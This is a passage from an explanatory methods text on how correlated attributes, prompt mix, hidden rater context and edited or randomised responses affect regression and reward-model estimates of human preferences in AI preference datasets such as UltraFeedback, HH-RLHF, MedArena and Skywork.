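Kobalczyk and van der Schaar weakened overlap in an UltraFeedback experiment by raising the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in training from 0 to 0.9. Accuracy on pairs in which the two disagreed fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so the reward models lost nearly half their advantage over chance, even though each training set had 15,000 pairs.

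Such pairs also become rarer in the training data as the correlation rises. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculate how common they are when the differences follow normal distributions. If ρ is the correlation, their share is

½ − arcsin(ρ) / π

| Correlation in training | Share of pairs in which the attributes disagree | Accuracy on such pairs | Variance of a regression weight, relative to no correlation |
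|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64.5% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 62.0% | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 59.7% | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 57.8% | 5.3 |

The last column applies to a regression in which the analyst has measured both attributes. Suppose that the differences in length and accuracy each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Accuracy then predicts a share ρ² of the variation in length. Only the remaining 1 − ρ² can show what length does on its own, so in a linear regression on n pairs

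variance of the weight on length = (variance of the noise) / (n × (1 − ρ²))

With a correlation of 0.9, 1 − ρ² is 0.19, so the variance is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times what it would be with no correlation. The standard error is 2.3 times as large. An analyst would need 5.3 times as many pairs to get the same precision.

Logistic regression behaves much the same way. When the responses are evenly matched, the standard error of a weight on an uncorrelated, standardised feature is roughly 2/√n, or 0.05 for a dataset with as many pairs as MedArena. A correlation of 0.9 with another feature would raise it to 0.12, and a true weight of 0.2 would often be indistinguishable from zero.

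The reward models in the UltraFeedback experiment lost accuracy at lower correlations than this calculation might lead one to expect. Most of the drop had occurred by a correlation of 0.6, where the variance of a regression weight is only 1.6 times as large as with uncorrelated attributes. The reward models' task was harder than a regression because their input was text, without scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They had to learn to recognize these attributes, and when two attributes usually occur together, a feature that mixes them predicts the training labels almost as well as features that separate them.

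With more than one control, the calculation replaces ρ² with R², the share of an attribute's variation that all the other features together predict. R² can be high even when no single correlation is. Five controls that are uncorrelated with one another, each with a correlation of only 0.4 with length, together predict 5 × 0.16, or 80%, of its variation. This makes the variance of the weight on length five times as large. Hou and colleagues report that this variance inflation factor is below 2 for all of their features. The regression can therefore separate the effects of those features, but a low factor does not rule out bias from an attribute missing from the list.

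When two attributes are positively correlated, the errors in their weights are also linked: if the regression overestimates one weight, it usually underestimates the other. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each weight is 5.3 times the uncorrelated value, but the variance of their sum is only about 1.05 times that value. The regression therefore estimates the combined effect of the two attributes fairly precisely and their separate effects much less precisely.

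The MedArena results look like a case of this. Wu and colleagues put all the style features on the same scale, yet the intervals for bold text and lists are about two and a half times as wide as the interval for headers. A strong correlation between bold text and lists would have that effect. Their counting method may have strengthened the correlation, because they counted a list item wherever a hyphen or an asterisk came before a space. Applied literally, that rule would also count the end of many bold phrases, since Markdown closes them with asterisks.

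Going by each weight separately, clinicians seem to like bold text (0.63) and dislike lists (−0.40). Increasing both by one standard deviation would add 0.23 to an answer's score, raising its chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%. If the two features are as closely correlated as they appear from the intervals, this combined estimate is more reliable than either weight alone.

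## How does the mix of prompts change the answer?

The clinicians on MedArena all asked medical questions, but on a general site, one regression may cover requests for recipes, code and comfort after a bereavement. A numbered list can help in a recipe but seem cold in a reply to someone grieving. If the regression gives lists a single weight, that weight is an average of these preferences and depends on what people asked.

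### What a comparison cancels

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so anything the prompt adds equally to their rewards disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose the reward has one part for the response and another for the prompt:

reward = f(response) + g(prompt)

log-odds of A over B = f(A) − f(B)

Raters choose between two responses to the same prompt, so their choices will not show whether they enjoy answers about holidays more than answers about tax. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) make the same point about votes on compar:IA, the French government's comparison site. A prompt's topic cannot predict which response wins, but it can change how much a feature of the responses matters.

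That kind of change does not cancel. If the value of lists depends on the prompt, then

log-odds of A over B = (weight of lists on this prompt) × (lists in A − lists in B)

and the prompt is still in the equation after the subtraction. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the effects of prompts are rarely just additive. In their example, raters have an ideal level of conciseness and like a response less the further it is from that level. The ideal is more concise for a summary than for a story, so the same cut could improve one and spoil the other.

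### How the pooled weight is formed

To keep the algebra linear, suppose again that raters report how much better A is than B on a continuous scale. Lists are worth +1 on how-to prompts and −1 on emotional ones. The variance of the difference in lists is 1 on how-to prompts, where one model often writes numbered steps and the other writes prose, and 0.25 on emotional prompts, where both models usually write paragraphs.

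A regression slope is a covariance divided by a variance. If the order of the responses is random, the average difference in lists is zero for both types of prompt, and the slope for the whole dataset is

pooled weight = sum of (share × variance × weight) / sum of (share × variance)

where each sum runs over the types of prompt. With an even mix, this gives

(0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 × (−1)) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.375 / 0.625 = +0.6

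With 10% how-to prompts and 90% emotional ones, it gives

(0.1 × 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 × (−1)) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25) = −0.125 / 0.325 = −0.38

The raters have the same tastes in both datasets, but an effect called prompt-mix confounding would lead a researcher with the first to report that people like lists and a researcher with the second to report that they dislike them. More records of the same kind would only make each researcher more confident.

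| Share of how-to prompts | Pooled weight on lists | Average weight, counting every prompt equally |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.95 | +0.80 |
| 50% | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| 10% | −0.38 | −0.80 |

The last column shows the average effect of adding one unit of lists to a response on a randomly chosen prompt. With an even mix, the gains and losses cancel, but the regression still gives +0.6 because each how-to pair counts four times as much as each emotional pair.

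Economists know this as the weighting problem of regression. *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024) credits the variance-weighted formula to a 1998 paper by Joshua Angrist. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) gives the formula for continuous variables, which would include word counts. In a simulation in *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026), the average effect was 1, but it was larger where the variable of interest varied more. An estimator with the same weighting gave 1.36.

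The variances depend on the language models that wrote the responses. Suppose a company keeps the same raters and the even mix of prompts but switches to new models whose use of lists differs as much on emotional prompts as on how-to prompts. The pooled weight then falls from +0.6 to zero. The formula is only approximate for logistic regression, partly because noise also affects the size of the weights, but the sign can flip in the same way.

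With several attributes in the regression, the weight on one can also absorb part of another's effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2021), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, show that this happens even when the controls are good enough to remove omitted-variable bias. Suppose that nobody cares about lists, and that warmth is worth 1 on emotional prompts and nothing on how-to prompts. Warm answers tend to contain lists on how-to prompts (a correlation of 0.5) and to avoid them on emotional ones (−0.5). If the mix is even and every variance is 1, lists and warmth are uncorrelated in the dataset as a whole. A regression on both will nevertheless give lists a weight of

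0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25

The usual check for correlated features would not detect the bias here, though it isn't always large. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found very little bias when they reanalysed Project STAR, an experiment on class sizes, but they found sizeable bias where treatment effects varied with the chance of receiving each treatment. Language models adapt their style to the prompt, so preference data may well resemble the second case.

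### How much do weights vary across real prompts?

Zilinskas and colleagues estimated formatting weights on 137,113 French votes, with a constant for each language model. Code blocks seemed not to matter in the dataset as a whole. One standard deviation more of them went with 0.8% higher odds of winning, which was not statistically significant. The weights for separate tasks were larger and had different signs:

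| Task | Votes | Code blocks (change in odds) | Bold text (change in odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | −1.0% | +26.7%* |
| Writing | 12,587 | −6.1%* | +15.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +13.1%* | +28.1%* |
| Summarisation | 2,943 | −4.5% | +34.7%* |
| Translation | 2,451 | +23.2%* | −11.8% |

An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval excludes zero. The effects are modest. If a response starts with an even chance of winning, a 13.1% increase in the odds raises that chance to about 53%, and a 6.1% decrease lowers it to about 48%. The task categories are also rough, because keyword rules sorted the prompts, nobody had validated those rules on this data, and about a third of the prompts ended up in "other". With nine tasks and five features, a few intervals would exclude zero by chance.

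Bold text had a positive estimated weight in all 14 subject areas, ranging from +15% in education to +64% in politics and government. For a feature like this, changing the mix of subjects would change the size of the pooled weight but probably not its sign.

The weight on bold text also fell from +30.1% when people voted after one message to +7.4% when they had sent several. Allowing the weights to differ by topic left this gap almost unchanged. About 89% of the votes came after a single message, so the pooled weight mostly describes short exchanges. But people chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different goals or tastes, so these votes cannot show whether a longer conversation makes anyone care less about bold text.

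### When the people who ask also judge differently

In the example with lists, everyone had the same tastes, and a researcher who knew each prompt's type could recover both weights. Knowing the type is no longer enough if the people who write certain prompts also judge responses differently. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and may like such answers more than other people do.

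Suppose that experts value jargon at +1 and novices at −1, whatever the question. Experts write 90% of the specialist prompts and 10% of the everyday ones, and jargon varies equally in all pairs. Separate linear regressions will give jargon a weight of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8

on specialist prompts and −0.8 on everyday prompts. It looks as though specialist questions call for jargon. A developer who acted on this would give jargon to every novice with a specialist question, and novices dislike it. Knowing the type of prompt does not help, because the prompt is only a sign of who is asking. In causal terms, the rater's expertise is a confounder, since it influences both the texts they see and the choices they make.

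Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how badly this can distort a reward model. They used HH-RLHF, in which one set of raters judged responses for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The prompts differ too, because people testing for harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. The original data therefore lack harmlessness judgements on the ordinary requests and helpfulness judgements on the provocations. An extended version fills these gaps with synthetic labels.

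The researchers built six training sets of 30,000 pairs and varied a parameter, ρ, the probability that a prompt's type matches the rater's objective. At ρ = 1 the two always match, as in the original data. At ρ = 0.5 they are unrelated. All the reward models received the rater's objective as a label, but not the type of prompt. The basic model took the objective as one more input. An "adversarial" model had a separate output for each objective, and its training penalised any internal representation of the text from which the objective could be guessed. (A third model had the separate outputs without the penalty.)

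| ρ in training | Basic model, matched cases | Basic model, mismatched cases | Adversarial model, matched cases | Adversarial model, mismatched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |
| 0.9 | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 0.7 | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.5 | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |

When prompt type and objective were inseparable (ρ = 1), all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. The adversarial method did slightly worse than the basic model there but helped at every other value of ρ, so it is useful only when the data include some exceptions to the pairing.

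Part of the failure at ρ = 1 is ordinary extrapolation, because the training data contained no provocations judged for helpfulness. The experiment was easier than real life in one respect, since the models received each rater's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that real datasets seldom record it.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), who produced the extended version of HH-RLHF, uses the term hidden context for anything that influences raters' choices but is not an input to the model of those choices, such as the rater's identity, their objective, or even the day of the week. The prompt is hidden context for a regression that uses only features of the responses, as most regressions on preference data do, but not for a reward model that reads the prompt.

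When hidden context is present, a Bradley-Terry model trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs provably ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points for each rival that a voter ranks below them.

The Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In one published example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80% of users and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units on average, but the answer that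 mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model will score it lower.

The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Chance of beating the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
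| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C, which no rater ranks first, A would have gotten the highest reward.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if it adds independent random variation of the same kind to every response, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. Tastes that depend on the prompt or the rater usually violate this condition, because they raise or lower the values of similar responses together. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

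Models can help detect missing context if they estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. Developers can then use these ranges to calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains, with hidden context responsible for the rest. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 on the two combined. A low r² is a sign that one set of scores is averaging over different standards, though it doesn't show what those standards are.

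### Why the same attribute wins in one dataset and loses in another

Movva and colleagues compared preferences for the same attributes across five datasets. Because each dataset had its own autoencoder, they chose general descriptions to use across all five. GPT-5-mini then marked which response better fit each description in 10,000 pairs per dataset. They estimated win-rate changes with length held fixed, as before.

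Several effects changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of that tone. Reddit users rewarded responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, but raters in Community Alignment penalised them.

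Reddit users may like humour more than Anthropic's raters do, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in how preferences were recorded. PRISM's organisers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where many people who enjoy jokes elsewhere might not want one. For Reddit, the researchers treated one comment as preferred if it had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other, so the preferences came from a crowd of readers who may never have compared the two. Reversals of this size are unlikely to be noise, but we cannot tell from this comparison how much of them is due to the prompts, the people or the procedures.

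Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may then cancel out or affect the language model unexpectedly. In a pooled linear regression, each dataset would count in proportion to its size and to how much the attribute varies within its pairs. Adding a large dataset full of jokes could therefore change the sign of the weight on humour.

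The problem can occur within a single dataset. Movva and colleagues trace the −34 points for sustainability in Community Alignment to prompts where the topic was irrelevant. The language model that wrote the responses was instructed to express diverse values, which probably explains why sustainability came up so often in answers to unrelated prompts.

Irrelevance may not be the whole explanation. In one of Movva and colleagues' examples, the user asks what is driving the growth of remote work, and the losing response names environmental concerns, which does answer the question. The penalty for mentioning sustainability also varied significantly with raters' politics and country. Movva and colleagues estimate an average weight of −0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.22 across raters. If individual weights follow a normal distribution, about a tenth of raters favoured such responses.

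We can learn little from the estimate about prompts on home insulation or electric cars, where sustainability is part of the subject. Movva and colleagues caution developers to make sure reward models do not apply the penalty to such prompts. A researcher could check whether the penalty holds for these prompts by labeling them and estimating a separate weight, if the dataset contains enough of them.

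### Stratifying, interactions and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to stratify, fitting a separate regression for each type of prompt. This assumes that the researcher has chosen the right types and that the weight is roughly constant within each, and it needs a lot of data. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that questions about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of prompts on Arena. A stable ranking of models on SQL alone needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total.

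An interaction keeps all the data in one regression and lets the weight change with the prompt:

log-odds of A over B = (b + c × emotional) × (lists in A − lists in B)

Here "emotional" is 1 for emotional prompts and 0 for the rest, so b is the weight on how-to prompts and b + c is the weight on emotional ones. With only these terms, the model gives the same result as stratifying by prompt type. It has fewer weights to estimate than stratifying only if we also assume that other weights, such as the one on length, are the same for every prompt.

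Frick and colleagues took the idea much further by training a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to read a prompt and output a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 models. Its predictions were better than the ordinary leaderboard's, and the improvement was several times as large as the leaderboard's own improvement over guessing. Averaging the scores over 100 to 250 prompts in a category such as maths gave nearly the same ranking as an ordinary regression, which needs thousands of votes. The scores describe language models rather than attributes, but the same method can output the coefficients of other regressions. It relies on similar prompts having similar weights, but it also worked on prompts from outside Arena. On LiveBench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with objectively scored answers, choosing the model with the best predicted score for each question gave better results than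 using any single model from the same pool for all of them.

A researcher can average the weights for each type of prompt to match a target mix, such as the prompts that a company's customers send, but the order of the steps matters. Suppose the data contain 10% how-to prompts and the target is an even mix. Giving the how-to records extra weight and running one pooled regression yields +0.6, because the how-to pairs still vary more in their use of lists. Estimating the two weights separately, as +1 and −1, and then averaging them yields zero, which is the average effect of adding lists on the target prompts. Frick and colleagues largely avoid this difficulty because Arena pairs models at random, regardless of the prompt, although the prompt still affects how much two responses differ in their use of lists.

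None of these remedies removes confounding by the people who write the prompts. In the jargon example, stratifying gives +0.8 and −0.8, and no reweighting of prompts turns these into the experts' +1 and the novices' −1. Testing the model on new votes would not expose the mistake, because experts would still write most of the new specialist prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about bias from the state raters are in when they judge, which a test cannot detect if the raters in the test data share it.

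Researchers can record who the raters are and what they want, or ask them to explain their choices. They can also break the link by having people judge responses to prompts that others wrote. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative group of people as the gold standard. However, someone who did not ask a question may not know which answer would have solved the problem. Exchanging only some of the prompts may still help. In the HH-RLHF experiment, making 10% of the training pairs (about 3,000) mismatched raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched cases from 53.5% to 58.9%.

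## Can edited or randomised responses isolate one attribute?

A researcher can edit the responses instead of looking for the right controls. Suppose they add headings to an answer that has none, leave the rest of the text alone and ask raters to choose between the two versions. Both versions contain the same facts, so accuracy stays fixed even if the researcher never measures it or thinks of it. If raters choose the version with headings 55% of the time, adding headings raises its win rate five percentage points above the 50% expected if headings made no difference, at least for those prompts and raters.

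A rewrite of this kind is a controlled edit. A short program can add headings, but changing an answer's tone or complexity requires rewording it, and researchers usually use a language model for that. Language models often change things they were instructed to leave alone.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else they ask it to change. In one example, they asked it to make a film review full of typos start with a consonant instead of a vowel. GPT-4o did so but also fixed the spelling, and the review's score from a reward model rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that start with a vowel, when it actually gives lower scores to reviews with typos.

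Their method, RATE, adds a second rewrite that restores the original value of the attribute. In the example, the second rewrite starts with a vowel again but keeps the corrected spelling, and its score is also −5.6. RATE then ignores the original and compares the two rewrites:

one rewrite: original − first rewrite = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

two rewrites: second rewrite − first rewrite = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

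Over many texts, the average difference between the two rewrites is

(value with the attribute + average effect of rewriting) − (value without it + average effect of rewriting)

and the effect of rewriting cancels. This relies on two assumptions. The unrequested changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be no more likely to fix typos when it makes a text positive than when it makes one negative. The effect of those changes on the score must also simply add to the effect of the attribute.

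Reber and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. In one test, they measured the effect of an opening vowel on a review's score, which should be zero. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel and gradually raised the share of misspelled words. As the share rose, the estimate from single rewrites became more negative, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. They also used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should again be about zero. Both estimates started near zero, but as the researchers strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the data, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

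The correction fails when the second rewrite reverses the unwanted change along with the attribute. For example, when told to make a response about a criminal justice degree more negative, GPT-4o changed a list of what the degree can do into a list of what it can't do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored both the claim and the tone, and the score rose to 0.109. The estimated effect of sentiment is about 0.07 with either method, but it includes the effect of reversing the claim.

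Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length in leading reward models when they used RATE than when they compared average scores. They suggest that much of the apparent bias towards long responses may come from the way people measured it. Their RATE results also suggested that one model designed to reduce this bias had improved less than it seemed, and might have started to penalise complexity instead.

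### Five edited attributes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same double rewrites to compare reward models with people. They chose five attributes that language models tend to overuse: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each one, GPT-4o produced 100 pairs of responses in which one response had more of the attribute. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner. Paid participants judged four of the attributes, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge of language technology.

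Four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset, scored the same pairs. On average they chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Both people and reward models chose the structured version in about nine pairs out of ten. Three LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

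Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each attribute with the choice. The mean correlation across the five attributes was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People liked some of the attributes and disliked others, so the human average does not describe any single attribute well.

The study also shows how far ordinary preference data can differ from an experiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated the human correlations in 2,500 Skywork pairs as well. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, these were close to the correlations on edited pairs. The other two attributes diverged:

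| Attribute | How often it won in the training data, when only one response had it | How often people chose the edited version that had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | about 90% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% |

Raters seem to like jargon in the training data but clearly dislike it in the experiment, where GPT-4o added technical terms without adding expertise. Omitted-attribute bias could explain this reversal, because technical terms in ordinary responses may accompany real expertise.

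But the raters, the prompts and the amount of jargon also differed. GPT-4o wrote one version for technically proficient readers and the other for non-experts. In the paper's example, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", which is more technical than most chatbots would be when answering a general question about exercise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people notice an attribute more when it is the main difference between two responses.

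The human judgements were also noisy. The published agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on only 14 (16%) of the 89 length pairs that had a clear winner. Three people choosing at random between two responses would agree on about a quarter of pairs, although the participants could also declare a tie.

Some edits changed more than one attribute. In the published example for vagueness, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one has eight labelled points. The reward models strongly favoured structure, so the labelled points may explain part of their apparent preference for vagueness.

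### Retraining on edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given attribute, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these edited pairs per attribute. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Attribute | Change in how often reward models chose the edited version | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
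|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But disagreement rose for sycophancy and structure. The reward models had already chosen structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often than people did, so training them to avoid both attributes overcorrected. The intervals for both increases and for the improvement on length include zero, so all three changes could be due to chance.

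The overcorrection is predictable from how the researchers built the new pairs. The response with the added attribute always loses, even if people like that attribute. It was also the worse response before the edit, so the pair does not isolate the attribute. Training on people's choices between two edited versions would avoid both problems, but someone would have to collect those choices.

### How many comparisons does an edit need?

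Many attributes have small effects, which take a lot of comparisons to detect. Suppose that an edited version would win 53% of the time in the long run. With n independent comparisons, the standard error of the observed win rate is about 0.5/√n. A standard test at the 5% level detects a difference if the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For an 80% chance of passing the test (80% power), the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors further away. That means

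0.03 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / √n

which gives n ≈ 2,200.

| True win rate of the edited version | Comparisons needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 64% | 100 |

An experiment with 100 pairs per attribute can therefore detect the dislike of jargon easily but would miss most effects of a few points.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for a small effect of this kind. They asked whether human feedback helps explain why language models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one with preference training and one without, continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. They then listed the words that the preference-trained version used more often, including "nuanced" and "underscore".

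Juzek and Ward had the trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, then picked 30 pairs in which one version had many of the listed words and the other had few. The two versions covered the same content and were almost equally long, at 105 and 104 words on average. Selecting versions instead of editing them avoids unnatural rewrites, but versions with more of the listed words may also differ in other aspects of style.

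Participants from Africa and Southeast Asia gave 4,039 usable ratings and chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each pair of texts received about 135 ratings. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between pairs and between participants, but the significance they report for it comes from testing whether the win rate differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is 50%. The regression results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the win rate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50% and could easily be due to chance. The 4,039 ratings provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones would. Using more pairs with fewer ratings each would have made better use of the participants' time.

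The effect reversed in pairs where the version with more of the words included "nuanced". That version won only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off, but they noticed the pattern only after collecting the data.

### Do regression weights predict the results of an experiment?

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a regression with controlled pairs. Language models chose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities, all much shorter than chatbot responses. For each kind of item, the researchers used 200 pairs in both orders with 50 wordings of the question, which gave 20,000 comparisons per model. They then fitted a logistic regression on features such as a number's size or a name's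 share of vowels.

They also built minimal pairs, in which one feature differs and the other listed features stay as constant as possible. The regression fitted to the original comparisons predicted win rates in these pairs well. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of 5.1 and 7.8 percentage points.

Multiples of ten show why the regression was necessary. In the original comparisons, they won between 37% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, so the models seemed to have either no preference or a preference against them. In minimal pairs, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate to between 81% and 85%. The original comparisons probably hid this preference because the models also favoured prime numbers and numbers with a high digit sum. A multiple of ten is never prime, and its final zero adds nothing to the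 digit sum.

This is encouraging for regression, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Nobody can measure the accuracy or relevance of a long answer as exactly as a computer can calculate a digit sum. The minimal pairs hold only the researchers' listed features constant, so an unlisted feature could bias both methods in the same way. The average errors of five to eight points are also larger than many of the effects researchers look for in preference data.

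### Randomising several attributes at once

Conjoint analysis, which marketing researchers introduced in the early 1970s, varies many attributes in the same experiment. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto work out which causal effects the method can identify. In one of their experiments, 311 Americans each chose between six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. A computer picked each candidate's age, religion, education, profession, income, race, gender and military service at random. The difference between the win rates of rich and poor candidates therefore estimates the effect of income, without controls or an assumption that the attributes' effects are additive.

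With AI responses, a researcher could flip a separate coin to decide whether each one should be accurate, long, warm in tone and divided by headings. This gives 16 possible versions of the response to each prompt. Combinations that are rare in ordinary preference data would then be as common as the rest, which guarantees overlap. But a language model still has to write the versions, and a request for warmth may also produce a longer answer, so the attributes of the finished texts may be correlated even though the coin flips were independent.

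The usual summary of such an experiment is the average marginal component effect, the change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over the option's other attributes and over the attributes of its rival. The average depends on how common each combination of attributes is. If headings add 20 points to the win rate of a long response and subtract 10 from that of a short one, their average effect rises with the share of long responses.

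| Share of responses that are long | Average effect of headings |
|---|---|
| 20% | −4 points |
| 50% | +5 points |
| 80% | +14 points |

An experiment that decides length by a coin flip will give an effect of +5 for headings, but a company whose model mostly writes short responses would lose votes by adding headings to all of them. The mix of prompts causes a similar problem in ordinary preference data, although in an experiment the researcher sets the mix of lengths and can change it.

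Few researchers have taken advantage of this. de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% gave every value of an attribute the same probability. They then reanalysed an experiment on women candidates and found that, with equal probabilities, being a woman had almost no effect on a candidate for Congress (−0.09 points, 95% interval −1.71 to 1.48). When they averaged over the combinations of attributes found among actual members of Congress, Republican women had a disadvantage and Democratic women had an advantage.

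One recommendation is to either draw the attributes from the distribution of interest or estimate interactions between attributes and reweight the results afterwards. For preference data, that distribution might be the responses a company's own model writes.

Researchers have to leave out combinations of attributes that make no sense. In another experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues did not show participants any immigrant doctors without a college education. A study of AI responses could not include a refusal that contains a complete answer. Without further assumptions, researchers cannot estimate an attribute's effect in the combinations they leave out.

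### What raters infer from an edit

An edit that changes only one thing in the text may still change several of the rater's beliefs. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of surveys that describe a country as either "a democracy" or "not a democracy" and ask whether people would support attacking it. The description also affects where people think the country is, so they may be less willing to attack a democracy because they imagine it in Europe. These surveys lack information equivalence, the paper's term for both groups holding the same beliefs about everything except the attribute under study.

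Adding citations to an answer could make raters think it is more accurate, even though the facts are the same. According to Dafoe and colleagues, people's inferences tend to follow the correlations they know from the real world. If well-formatted answers are usually better, adding headings to a response may therefore lead raters to judge it better. The edit changes only the formatting, but raters may still treat formatting as a sign of quality.

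This is not always a problem. A developer who wants to know whether headings win votes needs the full effect, including votes won because raters take headings as a sign of quality. But the same result would not show that raters value headings for their own sake, and raters who infer quality from headings could end up rewarding well-formatted mistakes.

Researchers can check whether raters infer other attributes from the edited one by using a placebo test, which asks about something the edit did not change. For example, if the edit only added headings, they could ask raters how many factual errors each version contains. If raters report fewer errors in the version with headings, they are inferring accuracy from the formatting.

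Dafoe and colleagues also tried three ways to prevent these inferences. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating background details helped, but only with inferences about those details and closely related ones. In a rating task, this could mean telling raters that an expert has checked both answers. Describing a situation in which chance decides the attribute reduced differences in all the background beliefs but raised other issues. In a rating task, a researcher could tell raters that the website switches headings on and off at random.

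### Edits that stand out and attributes that cannot change alone

When two responses differ in only one attribute, raters have nothing else to base their choice on. A rater who would not notice headings in an ordinary comparison may choose the version with headings every time. Hainmueller and colleagues warn that people may respond differently when an experiment focuses on a single attribute than when they weigh several at once.

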